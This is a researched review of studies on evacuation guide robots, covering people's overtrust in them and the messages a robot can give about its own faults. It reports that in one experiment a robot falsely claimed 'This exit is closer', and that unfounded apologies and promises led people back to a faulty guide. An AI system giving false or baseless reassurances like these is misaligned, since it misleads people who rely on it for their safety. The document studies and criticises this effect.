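# Robots That Signal Their Own Malfunction or Uncertainty During Emergency Evacuations

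## Guide robots, overtrust and the signals a robot can give about itself

A guide robot is a mobile robot that leads people to an exit in an emergency, or waits at a junction and points the way. Researchers have designed such robots mainly for large buildings such as offices, schools, shopping malls and high-rise housing. A guide robot can lose its way, or use an old map and head for an exit that no longer exists, and the people following it may be worse off than if they had relied on the signs. One proposed remedy is for the robot to signal that it is faulty or unsure, so that people stop following it. The proposal goes back to a simulated fire at the Georgia Institute of Technology, in which people followed a robot that had already guided them badly. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) concluded that such robots must either work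 perfectly or "clearly indicate when they are malfunctioning", though they did not test such an indication. The Christian Science Monitor quoted that line in *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*

### Why anyone wants a guide robot

Exit signs, floor lighting and loudspeakers work reasonably well, according to the roboticist Alan Wagner of Pennsylvania State University, but they are static and may not reflect the emergency at hand (*Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, 2021). A sign keeps pointing to an exit after fire or a crowd has blocked it. During the 2001 attack on the World Trade Center, loudspeaker announcements told people to return to their desks. It is also hard to get people to leave, because many assume an alarm is false and do nothing. After the 1993 bombing of the same buildings, some people were still at their desks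 six hours into the evacuation.

*Building and Maintaining Trust Between Humans and Guidance Robots in an Emergency* (Robinette, Wagner and Howard, 2013) notes that people who do leave tend to head for the main entrance, sometimes trampling one another there. Firefighters need time to arrive, but a robot that normally cleans floors or serves food would already be in the building. It could direct people to a less crowded exit and urge stragglers to move.

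Wagner describes several ways robots can guide evacuees. In the simplest, a robot drives to a fixed spot and directs people from there. Several such robots can direct evacuees from one junction to the next. A "shepherding" robot travels in front of the evacuees all the way out, which is technically much harder; in 2021 Wagner knew of shepherding robots only in simulation. A robot at a junction must signal a malfunction or uncertainty in the few seconds it takes a person to walk past, while a shepherding robot stays with its group and can correct itself on the way.

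Guide robots are still research machines. Zhou, Hunt and Bode (2026), in *Beyond Collision Avoidance*, write that legal liability and difficulties with trust largely keep robots out of authoritative guiding roles, and that the industry's usual fallback is for robots to freeze when they meet a crowd. Some current work gives robots more limited tasks. Snowdy, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Socially-Aware Autonomous Doorway Traversal and Payload Delivery for Emergency Assistance*, tested a robot that opens doors ahead of evacuees and fetches equipment for rescuers. In separate work on route-finding, *New AI Model Shows How to Evacuate for Fires* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, presents a model that identifies safe routes through a single-story floor plan during a fire. Better routes would remove some errors but would not help a robot with a broken sensor.

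### The standard experiment

Most experiments on guide robots use a variation of the same procedure, in which a robot leads a participant to a meeting room, either directly or by a needless detour meant to show that the robot makes mistakes. *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2015) used a virtual office on a computer screen, and the detour went through and around another room. *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) also used a virtual office, where the robot drove a figure eight around some cubicles. On arrival, both teams asked participants whether the robot had done a good job of guiding them, to check whether they saw the detour as a mistake.

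The emergency comes next. In the 2015 study, participants read that a fire alarm had gone off and that they would not survive unless they got out quickly. They had a 30-second countdown and could take any path without affecting their pay. The robot offers an exit, and something in the scene contradicts it. Robinette and colleagues used a lit exit sign pointing to another door, and participants could also leave the way they had come in. Nayyar and colleagues had a crowd of animated figures run left while the robot pointed right. In *Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* (2023), a physical experiment, a smoke alarm surprised the participants and the robot offered to lead them to a distant, less familiar exit. The experimenters record which exit each person takes and finish with a questionnaire. The "following rate" is the share of participants who take the robot's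 exit.

Researchers measure the effect of a message by comparing groups that differ only in the message. The two baselines are a robot that guided well and stayed silent, and a robot that took the detour and stayed silent. If an apology works as its designers intend, the share of people who follow the robot rises from the second baseline toward the first. A warning should lower that share, but the effect is hard to detect where few people follow the silent, flawed robot anyway. In both virtual offices, the robot's exit was about as far away as the main alternative, so participants lost nothing by following the robot. The share who followed it therefore measures reliance rather than harm.

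Researchers run these experiments either as staged emergencies, with a real building, a physical robot and a sham alarm, or as simulated evacuations, in a virtual building shown on a screen or in a headset. Wagner argues that people act differently when they believe they are in danger, so simulation findings need support from real-world experiments. But convincing shams are hard to arrange. Participants know they are in an experiment, an ethics board has to approve the deception, and news of it spreads across a university campus within days. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*, used immersive virtual reality partly for these logistical reasons and partly because a headset can record fine details such as how far a person stays from the robot.

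### Trust, overtrust and calibration

Trust, in this literature, is roughly reliance under risk. Robinette, Wagner and Howard's 2013 paper uses Wagner's earlier definition of trust as the belief that another agent will act to reduce one's risk when one's outcome is at stake. The definition comes with four conditions, all of which an evacuee meets. First, she must decide whether to follow the robot before she knows if it will reach a safe exit. Second, her outcome depends on the robot if she follows it. Third, her outcome is largely independent of the robot if she ignores it. Fourth, following a good guide is better for her than finding her own way, which is better than following a bad guide.

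The same paper illustrates this with values of 0 for being led out safely, −5 for searching for an exit alone and −20 for following a robot that fails. If the evacuee thinks the robot will guide her safely with probability *p*, following it has an expected value of −20(1 − *p*), compared with −5 for ignoring it. Following is therefore the better choice only when *p* is above 0.75.

*Overtrusting robots* (Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues, 2021) quotes a definition of overtrust that Wagner and two co-authors proposed in 2018, in which a person misunderstands the risk of an action because she underestimates the loss if the robot fails, the chance that it will fail, or both. By the numbers above, nobody should follow a robot that guides people safely only half the time. An evacuee who believes it works nine times in ten will follow it because she underestimates the chance of failure. Another may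 know that the odds are even but think the loss from a failure is 8 instead of 20. He will follow too, because he calculates an expected loss of 4 if he follows and 5 if he doesn't. A message about the robot's reliability would correct only the first evacuee's mistake.

The calculation also shows that following a doubtful robot is not always overtrust. If smoke has hidden the signs and searching alone counts as a loss of 15, following is the better choice at any *p* above 0.25. Whether a participant overtrusted the robot therefore depends on the alternatives available to that person.

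Aroyo and colleagues distinguish overtrust from automation bias, the tendency to think technology is more capable than it is, and from complacency, the failure to keep watching a system that needs watching. Overtrust overlaps with both, but it is more active than complacency because the person assumes the machine has an ability it lacks.

Trust calibration means raising or lowering a person's trust to match the robot's reliability. *Towards a Theory of Longitudinal Trust Calibration in Human–Robot Teams* (de Visser, Peeters and colleagues, 2020) calls the downward correction dampening and the upward one repair. *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* (Mazzola, Ali and colleagues, 2025) makes trust that matches a robot's skills the aim of design. Guide-robot research began with raising trust, because a robot can't guide people to safety if they won't follow it. The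 2013 paper does discuss an "overly trusting" evacuee, who sees no risk in following, but it recommends that the robot explain the situation honestly and gives increased trust as the expected benefit.

### What a robot can signal

The most direct signal is a malfunction announcement, in which the robot tells people that it is currently faulty and that they should not rely on it. For example, it could say, "My navigation has failed. Do not follow me. Use the exit signs."

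A robot's error admission concerns a past mistake, and its usual purpose is trust repair, an attempt to restore trust after an error. In the timing study by Robinette and colleagues, for example, the robot said "I'm very sorry it took so long to get here". Esterwood and Robert (2022), in *A Literature Review of Trust Repair in HRI*, define an apology as an expression of remorse together with an explicit or implicit admission of guilt. A listener can't tell from this admission alone whether the fault is still there. The admission often comes with a promise, such as "I promise to be a better guide next time", which suggests that the fault is gone. Error admission is therefore a poor substitute for a malfunction announcement, although in both the robot acknowledges a problem.

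Explanations give a reason for the robot's directions, such as "This exit is closer." Evacuees can use the reason to judge the advice for themselves only if it is true and they can check it. In the timing study, the robot displayed that sentence even though its exit was about as far away as the marked one. Nayyar and colleagues also tried a placebic explanation, which is worded as a reason but adds no relevant information. Their robot asked people to follow it "because I am a robot".

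A confidence display shows how sure the robot is of its current output, using a number, light, face, gesture or a phrase such as "I am 60 percent sure that this exit is clear." Unlike the malfunction announcement, it leaves the decision to the evacuee, who has to weigh the figure against the alternatives while an alarm is sounding. With the costs in the 2013 paper, 60 percent would be too low to justify following the robot, but few evacuees would work that out.

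Finally, a robot can warn people of its limits before anything goes wrong, for instance by saying "I can lose my way in thick smoke." Such a warning describes a type of situation, so the listener has to remember it and recognize the situation when it comes.

### Who speaks, when, and about what

Studies that seem to test the same signal often differ in ways that matter more than the signal's wording. A reader can find most of these differences by asking three questions.

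In the Georgia Tech experiment, a member of the research staff, not the robot, told some participants that the robot had broken down, so the warning came with whatever authority that person had. A robot that announces its own fault needs working hardware to detect the fault and deliver the message, and the listener has to believe a device that has just said it is unreliable.

A robot's message can come before the alarm, when people are choosing whether to follow it, or while it is already guiding them. Robinette and colleagues compared the first two. One group saw a promise to be a better guide "next time" on reaching the meeting room, and another saw a promise to be a better guide "this time" after the emergency had begun. Neither they nor Nayyar and colleagues tested a message partway along the escape route. A fault that develops there is harder for people to respond to, because they have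 to reverse a decision they have already acted on.

Messages also differ in whether they concern a past error, a present fault, general limits or a probability. The robot's apology for the slow trip concerns a past error, whenever the robot gives it. The staff member's remark was about a present fault, and it came from a person before the alarm. Findings about either message are weak evidence about the other, and weaker still about a robot that announces a present fault just as people are choosing what to do.

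### Following is not the same as trusting

Researchers measure trust by what people do or by what they say, and the timing study used both measures. Participants chose an exit, then agreed or disagreed that they had trusted the robot when choosing, or answered that trust had played no part. Robinette and colleagues focused on the exit choices because they had found a correlation of 0.745 between the two measures in earlier work. That high correlation is the best argument for treating the measures as interchangeable, but Wagner reports that people's recorded movements often conflict with what they say they did.

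People can follow a robot without trusting it, because they see no other way out or because they think the experimenter wants them to. They can also trust it and stay put. The 2013 paper describes a parent who believes the robot but will not leave without a child. People also change their minds on the way. Nayyar and colleagues counted participants as following the robot only if they ended up in the corridor to its exit.

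The threshold in the earlier calculation is another reason not to rely on stated trust alone. A warning that lowers a person's estimate of the robot from 0.95 to 0.80 would show up clearly on a questionnaire but would not change which exit anyone takes. A drop from 0.80 to 0.70 would hardly register on the questionnaire, but it crosses the threshold, so the person should stop following the robot. A study that reports only stated trust could therefore judge a signal effective even if everyone would keep following the faulty robot.

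## Staged fire emergencies with a real robot

A test with a physical robot in a smoke-filled hallway contradicted Paul Robinette and Alan Wagner's prediction that people would abandon a guide robot that had just led them astray. Participants in their earlier virtual office experiments had often done so. The theory of trust they developed with Ayanna Howard of Georgia Tech also implied that an evacuee who has seen a robot fail will judge the risk of following it too high. *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner, Robinette and Howard, 2018) describes the prediction and the test.

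### The fire at Georgia Tech

The researchers recruited 42 volunteers, most of them college students, who expected to follow a robot to a conference room, read an article and answer questions about it. Nobody told them to expect an emergency. According to The Christian Science Monitor, the researchers said they were also testing how well the robot could guide people to a room, so a mistake on the way would not have seemed strange.

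In WUSF's radio segment *Would You Trust A Robot To Rescue You From A Burning Building?*, Robinette described the robot as having a red base with four wheels, a lighted sign reading "emergency guide robot" and two arms holding LED wands. The arms reflected earlier design studies. Wagner reports in the lecture slides *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations* that a robot's movement alone was not enough to convey directions, while people easily understood a robot with several arms.

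The main experiment in Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) had 26 participants. A hidden researcher drove the robot that guided each of them to a conference room. The robot took 13 participants straight there, but led the other 13 into the wrong room and circled twice before continuing. Once the participant was in the conference room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off a smoke alarm. The participant opened the door and saw the smoke and the robot, now brightly lit, with its arms pointing toward the back of the building. The exit there was unfamiliar and had no exit sign, unlike the doorway the participant had entered through.

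All 26 participants followed the robot. Only half had seen it enter the wrong room, although Computerworld reported that all of them had. The total leaves out some people who never chose whether to follow the robot. Engadget's *Humans trust this emergency robot more than common sense* (2016) mentions two who never left the conference room and two whom the researchers removed from the study.

According to Wagner and his co-authors, most participants recognized the detour as a mistake and followed the robot anyway. With only 13 participants, the experiment rules out a large effect of the detour but not a modest one. If one person in ten would refuse to follow a robot after such a detour, about a quarter of all groups of 13 would contain no refusers. If half would refuse, only about one group in 8,000 would contain none.

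### Three attempts to put people off

The researchers then ran 16 more participants in three exploratory conditions, each with a different kind of failure.

| Condition | Participants | What went wrong | Followed the robot | Stayed beside it | Went back to the marked exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route | 13 | Nothing | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Circuitous route | 13 | Detour before the alarm | 13 | 0 | 0 |
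| Broken robot | 5 | Robot stopped before the alarm and an experimenter said it had broken down | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Immobilized robot | 5 | Robot immobile | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Incorrect guidance | 6 | Robot pointed to a dark, blocked room during the emergency | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The row for the immobilized robot is inferred from totals Robinette gave on the radio for all 42 participants: 37 followed the robot, two stood beside it and three went to the front door. Subtracting the known results of the other conditions leaves four followers and one person who went to the front door. Wagner and colleagues report that 27 of the 29 people who experienced a failure followed or stood by the robot, while Robinette's totals imply 26. The one-person difference is apparently in the immobilized group.

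Only the dark room deterred more than one person. Furniture partly blocked its doorway, and no exit was visible inside. Gizmodo reports that two of the six participants squeezed past a couch and went in. Two stood with the robot until the researchers came to get them, and two turned around and left by the marked exit. All six said later that they would not trust the robot again.

The six people in the dark-room condition are enough to show that something changed. Across the main experiment and this condition, four of 32 people did not follow the robot, and all four were in the dark-room group. If the dark room had made no difference, that would happen by chance about once in 2,400 times. The researchers seem to have added this condition after the main experiment, so they did not randomly assign people between the two, but the difference is too large for that alone to explain.

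The size of the effect is much less certain and depends on what counts as success. Four of the six stopped following the robot, but only two of them walked out. The other two stayed beside the robot, having given up on its directions or at least hesitated over them, and didn't choose another way to go. If success only means not following the robot, staying there was better than going into the dark room, but in a real fire they would have been standing in smoke, and neither action would have got them out.

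### What the "broken" message tested

The broken-robot condition was the closest that the Georgia Tech experiment came to a warning. News reports often said, correctly, that people followed a robot after learning that it was broken, but this is easy to misread because they learned it before the emergency began. The robot stopped on the way to the conference room, and an experimenter told the participant that it had broken down. The participant then went into the room, and the smoke and the alarm came later. When the door opened, the robot was lit up and pointing to an exit as if it were working.

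A participant could easily have concluded that someone had fixed the robot. The experimenter had described a fault at one moment, and what the participant saw a little later was newer evidence that the fault was gone. Similarly, a person who hears in the morning that an elevator is out of order will still take it in the afternoon if the doors open and the lights are on.

The kind of fault also matters. The robot had stopped moving, but its job in the emergency was to point the way, and a robot that can't move may still be able to point to the correct exit. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the experimenter told participants to ignore any later directions from the robot, or that its map or navigation was unreliable. Participants had to judge for themselves whether a breakdown on the way to a meeting made the robot's directions less reliable in a fire.

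The experimenter's remark was very different from a malfunction announcement by the robot, so the result cannot show whether an announcement would work, although people sometimes treat the condition as evidence that one would fail.

There were also only five participants. Even if the remark had a useful effect, leading a third of all people to ignore the robot, a group of five would all follow it about 13 percent of the time.

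The result is evidence against a weaker safeguard, in which building staff mention beforehand that a robot has been having trouble but leave it switched on. All five participants had heard such a remark shortly before the alarm, but none acted on it once the robot began to point. A robot that announced a fault but kept its arms lit and pointing might have the same problem, because its gestures would contradict its words.

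### From an observed error to a recommended signal

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* reports that the researchers found only one way to stop people from following the robot, which was to have it make errors during the emergency itself. This result comes from a handful of people. The paper also recommends that such robots must work perfectly or indicate their malfunctions, but the experiment did not test this.

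The recommendation follows from the result only if people would react to a robot's statement about a fault as they reacted to a fault they could see. Participants in the dark-room condition could look through the doorway and see for themselves that there was furniture and no exit. A malfunction announcement is most needed where people cannot check the directions, for example when the robot is sending them down a long corridor toward a locked door.

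The assumption is still plausible. A robot's statement that it is malfunctioning can be clearer than a visible error, since a person who sees a robot point at a couch may wonder whether the exit is behind it. The robot can also make the statement before anyone has walked the wrong way. These are good reasons to test the recommendation. The Georgia Tech Research Institute's plans for future research included studying how robots "might indicate the level of trust that should be given to them".

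In the radio interview, Robinette said a robot should be able to tell people when it might not be working perfectly and when it is doing a different task from the one they think it is doing. He agreed with the host that it needed some humility, and added that it should tell people when it has made a mistake and whether they should trust it in the future. Warning people that it might not be working perfectly is close to a malfunction announcement or a confidence display, while telling them about a mistake is an error admission. Gizmodo described the proposal more forcefully, as a robot that orders people to stop trusting and following it.

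A direct test of whether a robot's warning makes people less likely to follow it would not need many participants, because nearly everyone follows a silent robot in this setting. If 13 participants heard an announcement and 13 did not, a drop in following from everyone to half would reach the usual standard of statistical significance about 87 percent of the time. The Georgia Tech team had already run an experiment of that size. The harder part is persuading participants that the fire is real.

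### Why people followed

The participants' own explanations are only partly helpful. When asked whether they had trusted the robot, 81 percent indicated that following it meant they trusted it. Wagner and colleagues suspect that these people inferred this afterwards from what they had done. According to Engadget, some participants said they followed the robot because of the words "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side. Others said they saw and smelled the smoke but did not feel in immediate danger, and several attributed the risk to the experiment.

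Wagner reports that few participants noticed the exit sign because they were focused on the robot, so the sign mattered less than the researchers had intended. Wagner and colleagues therefore doubt that the situation met their own conditions for trust, which require a person to recognize that there is a choice. But every participant had recently entered through the marked doorway, so they knew of another way out even if they had not seen the sign, though they may not have thought of it.

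The paper also suggests other reasons why participants may have followed the robot. They may have realized that they were in no real danger, wanted to be polite, or thought that they had to follow it to complete the experiment. Participants gave the emergency low scores for realism, although their answers on a separate scale showed a clear rise in confusion.

The result would mean something different if participants did not believe the fire was real. The 75 percent threshold for following a robot assumes a large loss if the robot fails. Someone who thinks the smoke is part of a study risks only a short walk, so she can sensibly follow a robot she considers unreliable. She may also ignore a warning that she would obey in a real fire, in which case a staged test would underestimate the warning's effect.

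A sense of duty to the experimenter is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because people also defer to robots when they do not know they are being studied. Wagner and colleagues describe an experiment by Booth and others in which a robot asked students to let it into a locked dormitory. When it posed as a food delivery robot, about 80 percent of the people it approached alone let it in. Fifteen participants thought the robot might be carrying a bomb, and 13 of them still opened the door. Opening a door is a much smaller commitment than walking through smoke, but those 13 people were clearly not acting on trust.

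The remaining explanations lead to different expectations about a malfunction announcement. Wagner has suggested that people think robots know more than they really do and never make mistakes. Announcing a fault would directly contradict that belief. The Georgia Tech team also suggested that the robot became an authority figure under time pressure, and Wagner and colleagues cite research in which people in emergencies become passive and accept most instructions. If that is the reason, people might obey "Do not follow me" as readily as they obeyed the pointing arms, whatever they thought of the robot's reliability. If people instead fix on the most obvious route, they would probably hear the announcement because their attention is on the robot, but they might then stand still like the two participants outside the dark room. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, but an announcement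 that also named another exit would be useful under all of them.

### Later evacuations at Penn State

Wagner's group later staged a larger series of evacuations. *Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* covers 112 participants, some alone and some in groups, and reports that 95.28 percent followed the robot's guidance. No whole number out of 112 gives that percentage, but 101 out of 106 does, so the researchers probably left six people out of the calculation. They compared a single shepherding robot with several robots posted along the route. People waited about equally long before setting off in every condition, but got out sooner with several robots.

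The situation differed from the Georgia Tech experiment, although the high figure is similar. *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure for the condition with one robot and one participant. The robot led the participant directly to a cubicle and stayed in the room. Four minutes after the participant sat down to read, an experimenter set off the smoke alarms, and the robot turned to the door and gestured toward it. It then led the way to the farther of two exits. Both exits had signs, and the researchers gave participants no reason to prefer either one.

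In this condition, 12 of the 14 participants followed the robot. This was hardly overtrust, since the robot had done its one previous task well and its exit was a proper one. The other two participants show that some people ignore a robot that has done nothing wrong, so not every refusal in an experiment with a warning would be caused by the warning.

Neither this procedure nor the general one in *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar and Wagner, 2023) includes a robot that makes an error, explains its directions or reports a fault. After nearly 70 participants, Nayyar and Wagner still planned to study what people do when the robot changes direction partway through the evacuation, guides them through a closed door or tells them to shelter in place, and when actors in the hallway ignore it. The change of direction is the most relevant, because a robot that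 discovers its own mistake on the way would have to turn its followers around. The overall figure of 95.28 percent pools different conditions, so it cannot show how people respond to such a change.

Nayyar, Paik and colleagues also used the recordings to build a model of how evacuees move. They wanted a robot to be able to tell whether a person is following it and decide how best to communicate with that person. Both abilities would help a robot that needs to call off an evacuation. Software located each person's ankle in video from hallway cameras, and the researchers converted the pixels into positions on the floor. They then trained a standard machine-learning method to predict where the person would be from where the person and the robot had been a quarter of a second earlier. When they trained the model on 11 people at a time and tested it on the twelfth, the average error was 9.9 centimeters.

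Nayyar and colleagues call it a "shocking result" that people behave so predictably during an evacuation. It is less surprising given the short interval. At an ordinary walking pace, a person covers only about 30 centimeters in a quarter of a second, and someone following a robot down a hallway will mostly keep going the same way. When the researchers applied the model to recordings from a simulated building, where the scale and speeds were different, the average error rose to 6.7 meters, which could put a person's predicted position in the wrong corridor. They attribute part of this increase to noisy camera calibration.

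The larger problem for studying warnings is that the model learned only from people who followed the robot. The researchers excluded the two participants who did not, because they wanted to model following. The model therefore predicts the next step of someone who has already decided to follow. It has no examples of people who hesitate, stop trusting the robot or turn back, and a robot would need to recognize such behavior to know whether its warning had worked.

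Wagner has made preventing overtrust a research program of its own. Penn State's *No Time to Explain* describes a project to develop robots that help people calibrate their trust during evacuations. In a February 2024 lecture, *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies*, Wagner still described people as relying on robots when they should not.

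## Simulated evacuations in which the robot admits an error

Nearly everyone followed the robot in the staged fires, so no message from it could have increased that share much. In computer simulations, many people stop following a robot after one mistake, so researchers can test whether a message persuades them to follow it again. They designed almost all the messages in these experiments to do that. The results therefore mainly show how admitting an error affects people's reliance on a robot that has already performed badly.

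### One bad performance on screen

In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) measured how much less people rely on a robot after it fails and offers no message. They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant had to find the exit of a maze-like virtual office in two rounds with different layouts, and chose before each round whether to have a robot guide.

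In the emergency version, participants had 60 seconds to get out and "survive". The researchers told them beforehand that people with a good robot typically survived, people with a bad robot typically did not, and about half of those without a robot survived. By those figures, using the robot made sense if it was more likely to be good than bad.

Of the 129 participants, 90 chose the robot as their guide in the first round. For 30 of them it drove straight to the exit, and 29 of those chose it again. For the other 60 it either took a wandering route too long to finish in the time allowed or stopped in a corner with no exit in sight. Only 31 of those 60 chose it again, and the kind of failure made almost no difference. Participants did not know that the robot performed the same way in both rounds, so it failed all 31 again.

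One failure therefore deterred about half of the people who had been willing to use the robot, while the detour in the Georgia Tech fire deterred none of the 13 who saw it. The 31 who kept using the robot were not all relying on it. In their comments, 13 mentioned curiosity, which they could follow safely in a simulation. Eight thought the robot did better than they would alone, and six expected it to improve.

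Participants' choices also depended on what they could lose. In another version of the experiment, they lost part of a $1 bonus if they were slow. Of the 60 who had seen the robot fail, 42 chose it again, but only 24 said they trusted it. Of the 30 who had seen it succeed, 25 chose it again.

The researchers had tried other failures in a pilot study and dropped them because participants did not notice anything wrong. Some followed a robot for more than 15 minutes while it searched everywhere except where the exit was. Others watched it drive into a wall repeatedly without understanding that it had failed. These trials are a good argument for having robots announce malfunctions, because a robot's software might detect such a fault long before the people following it do. The paper ends by calling for ways to let a robot tell people when they should and should not trust it.

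### Eight versions of the same evacuation

In their timing study, Robinette and colleagues added messages to this kind of experiment. The messages appeared in a speech bubble above the robot, either on arrival at the meeting room or during the 30-second evacuation that followed. The researchers analyzed results from 319 people in eight conditions. In seven of those conditions, the robot had taken the circuitous route to the meeting room.

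| Route to the room | Message | When it appeared | Followed the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient | None | – | 40 of 56 (71%) |
| Circuitous | None | – | 14 of 58 (24%) |
| Circuitous | Empty speech bubble | During the emergency | 15 of 38 (39%) |
| Circuitous | "I promise to be a better guide next time." | On reaching the room | 10 of 25 (40%) |
| Circuitous | "I'm very sorry it took so long to get here." | On reaching the room | 14 of 34 (41%) |
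| Circuitous | "I'm very sorry it took so long to get to the meeting room." | During the emergency | 21 of 34 (62%) |
| Circuitous | "I promise to be a better guide this time." | During the emergency | 26 of 33 (79%) |
| Circuitous | "This exit is closer." | During the emergency | 30 of 41 (73%) |

The paper states the rates for the two silent robots but shows the others only in a chart. The counts for the six speech-bubble groups are reconstructed from the group sizes, the p-values and the total of 170 followers, and are the only counts that fit all of these.

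The detour worked as the researchers intended on most people, but 21 of the 58 who had followed the silent robot on it still said the robot had done a good job. It was easy to evacuate without the robot. Of the 149 people in all conditions who did not follow it, 126 took the nearby marked exit and only five ran out of time.

When the robot apologized or made a promise on arrival, participants were not significantly more likely to follow it than a robot that had taken a roundabout route and said nothing. When it apologized or made a promise during the emergency instead, they were about as likely to follow it as a robot that had never made a mistake. Claiming that its exit was closer had the same effect, although both exits were about equally far away.

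This result adds to concerns about overtrust. Participants had seen the robot guide them once, and it had done so badly. The apology gave them no reason to think the fault was fixed, and the promise came with no evidence. Both still made people more willing to follow the robot, even though the messages would have been the same if it had been pointing toward a locked door.

Robinette and colleagues advise that a robot should wait to address its mistake until the next time someone has to decide whether to trust it. This is sensible if the robot has recovered. If the fault is still there, the same advice would draw people back to a bad guide, whereas a malfunction announcement is meant to keep them away from it.

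### Is it the timing?

The researchers had predicted that timing would make no difference. They ruled out forgetting as the explanation because everyone in the analysis could still identify the message afterwards. They conjecture that a promise about "this time" applies to the choice in front of the participant, unlike a promise about "next time", which may never come.

That conjecture fits the promise better than the apology, and the data show the same pattern. The late promise did significantly better than the early one (79 against 40 percent, p = 0.003), but the late apology did not (62 against 41 percent, p = 0.089). The late apology differed significantly from the silent robot and the early apology did not, but that does not establish a difference between the two apologies. The evidence that timing matters therefore comes mainly from the promise, whose wording changed along with its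 timing, and a promise to do better "this time" is a stronger commitment whenever it is made.

If timing does matter, it may help explain the broken-robot condition at Georgia Tech. The experimenter's remark that the robot had broken down also came before the alarm and seemed to have no effect on what people did later. Perhaps a message given before the alarm loses most of its effect, whether it is meant to raise or lower trust. This is only an analogy, since one message was an apology in a cartoon bubble and the other was a statement from a person.

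### The people who missed the message

A bigger problem is that the researchers excluded 29 percent of the 450 people with usable answers for failing a question about the robot's message. At the end, participants had to pick the best description of the message from a list of nine, which included decoys such as "The robot recited poetry."

This check could not work the same way for the two silent robots, which had no message to remember. The groups with silent robots kept 56 and 58 people, while each group with a speech bubble kept between 25 and 41. If all the failures came from the groups with a bubble, about 39 percent of the people in those groups failed the check.

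The exclusions probably make the late messages look more effective than they were. Someone who ran straight for the exit sign had little chance to read a bubble above the robot, so the check would tend to remove people who ignored the robot.

The researchers recruited 480 people, or 60 per condition if they divided them evenly. In the worst case, everyone missing from the late-promise and late-apology groups would have ignored the robot. The share of people who followed it would then be 43 percent instead of 79 for the promise, and 35 percent instead of 62 for the apology. The rate for the promise would still be well above the silent robot's 24 percent, but the rate for the apology would not. The true rates are probably between these figures and the published ones.

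Robinette and colleagues compared each message with the silent, circuitous robot. The empty speech bubble is a fairer baseline for the late messages because it also draws the eye to the robot, and 39 percent of people followed the robot in that condition. By the same kind of test, the late promise and the claim about the closer exit still did clearly better than the empty bubble (p = 0.001 and p = 0.003), but the late apology fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). The early promise and the early apology, at 40 and 41 percent, did no better than the empty bubble.

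The best-supported finding is that people are more willing to follow a robot that has failed them if it makes a promise or gives a reason as they decide whether to. The evidence that admitting the error is enough by itself is weaker.

The failed checks also matter for designing malfunction announcements, because a real evacuation would include the people who don't notice the announcement. If close to 39 percent of evacuees miss a line of text above a robot, the announcement will need to be much harder to overlook.

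### From the screen to the building

It is unclear how far these findings apply in a real corridor. Nayyar and Wagner (2018), in *When Should a Robot Apologize*, a follow-up to the timing study, cite work by Atkinson and Clark which found that human behavior carries over to virtual environments. *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* describes a preregistered comparison, in which the researchers fixed their plan before repeating an earlier physical evacuation in virtual reality. Exit choices, evacuation times and trust in the robot corresponded closely between the two.

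That is good evidence for headset studies of a robot that leads people to a room and later offers them a distant exit. It is not conclusive for robots that have made a mistake, because their results differ most between a screen and a building. After the robot took a detour, 24 percent of people followed the silent robot in the browser game, while everyone followed it in the smoke-filled building. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) acknowledge this conflict and say it is difficult to determine which setting is closer to a real emergency.

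If everyone in a real fire follows the robot anyway, as in the physical experiment, an apology cannot make more people follow it and is harmless in that respect. If people behave more like the online participants, many will stop following a bad guide on their own, and an apology could persuade them to follow it again.

### Less capable but more welcome

Other studies help to explain why an admission of error can increase reliance. In *The effect of social-cognitive recovery strategies on likability, capability and trust*, Cameron, de Saille and colleagues (2021) showed 326 people a video of a robot guiding a visitor through a university building. The robot leaves the elevator on the wrong floor, explores briefly and has to go back. In one version it says nothing about the mistake. In the others it apologizes, identifies the cues that it is on the wrong floor, or does both. In every version,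 the robot and the visitor eventually reach the right place.

The apology made viewers rate the robot as less capable (3.56 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.81 without an apology) but also made them more willing to use such a robot (4.57 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.24). Identifying the mistake raised the capability rating but had no clear effect on willingness to use the robot. How much people liked the robot was the best predictor of their willingness to use it, and capability ratings did not significantly improve the prediction.

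Viewers thought the robot that apologized was less competent, but they wanted to use it more. This weakens the common-sense argument that warnings work because people stop following a robot once they think it is less competent. Opening a warning with a polite "I'm sorry" might therefore make it less effective. However, the differences were small, nobody in the study had to follow a robot, and the viewers saw the apology lead to a successful trip.

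Cameron and colleagues suggest that capability could matter more when there is something at stake. Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025) used a more dangerous, though still virtual, setting in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*. They sent 44 students on simulated military missions behind a partner that was supposed to detect explosives and lead the way around them. Half of the students followed a four-legged robot, and the other half followed a human soldier. Partway through each mission, a bomb went off a few meters ahead.

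On one of each student's two missions, the partner then said, "I failed to advise you correctly", and added that its sensor had been too weak to detect the explosive. This admission comes closer to reporting a present fault than an apology for a slow trip does. The partner did not say that anyone had replaced the sensor, so a careful listener should have expected it to miss the next explosive as well.

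The average rating of the partner's ability fell from 4.0 to 2.4 on a five-point scale after the explosion, then rose to 3.0 after the statement. The researchers had expected the statement to make it harder for the partner to regain a reputation for competence. Ratings of the partner's goodwill and integrity returned almost to their original levels. The pattern was the same for the robot and the human.

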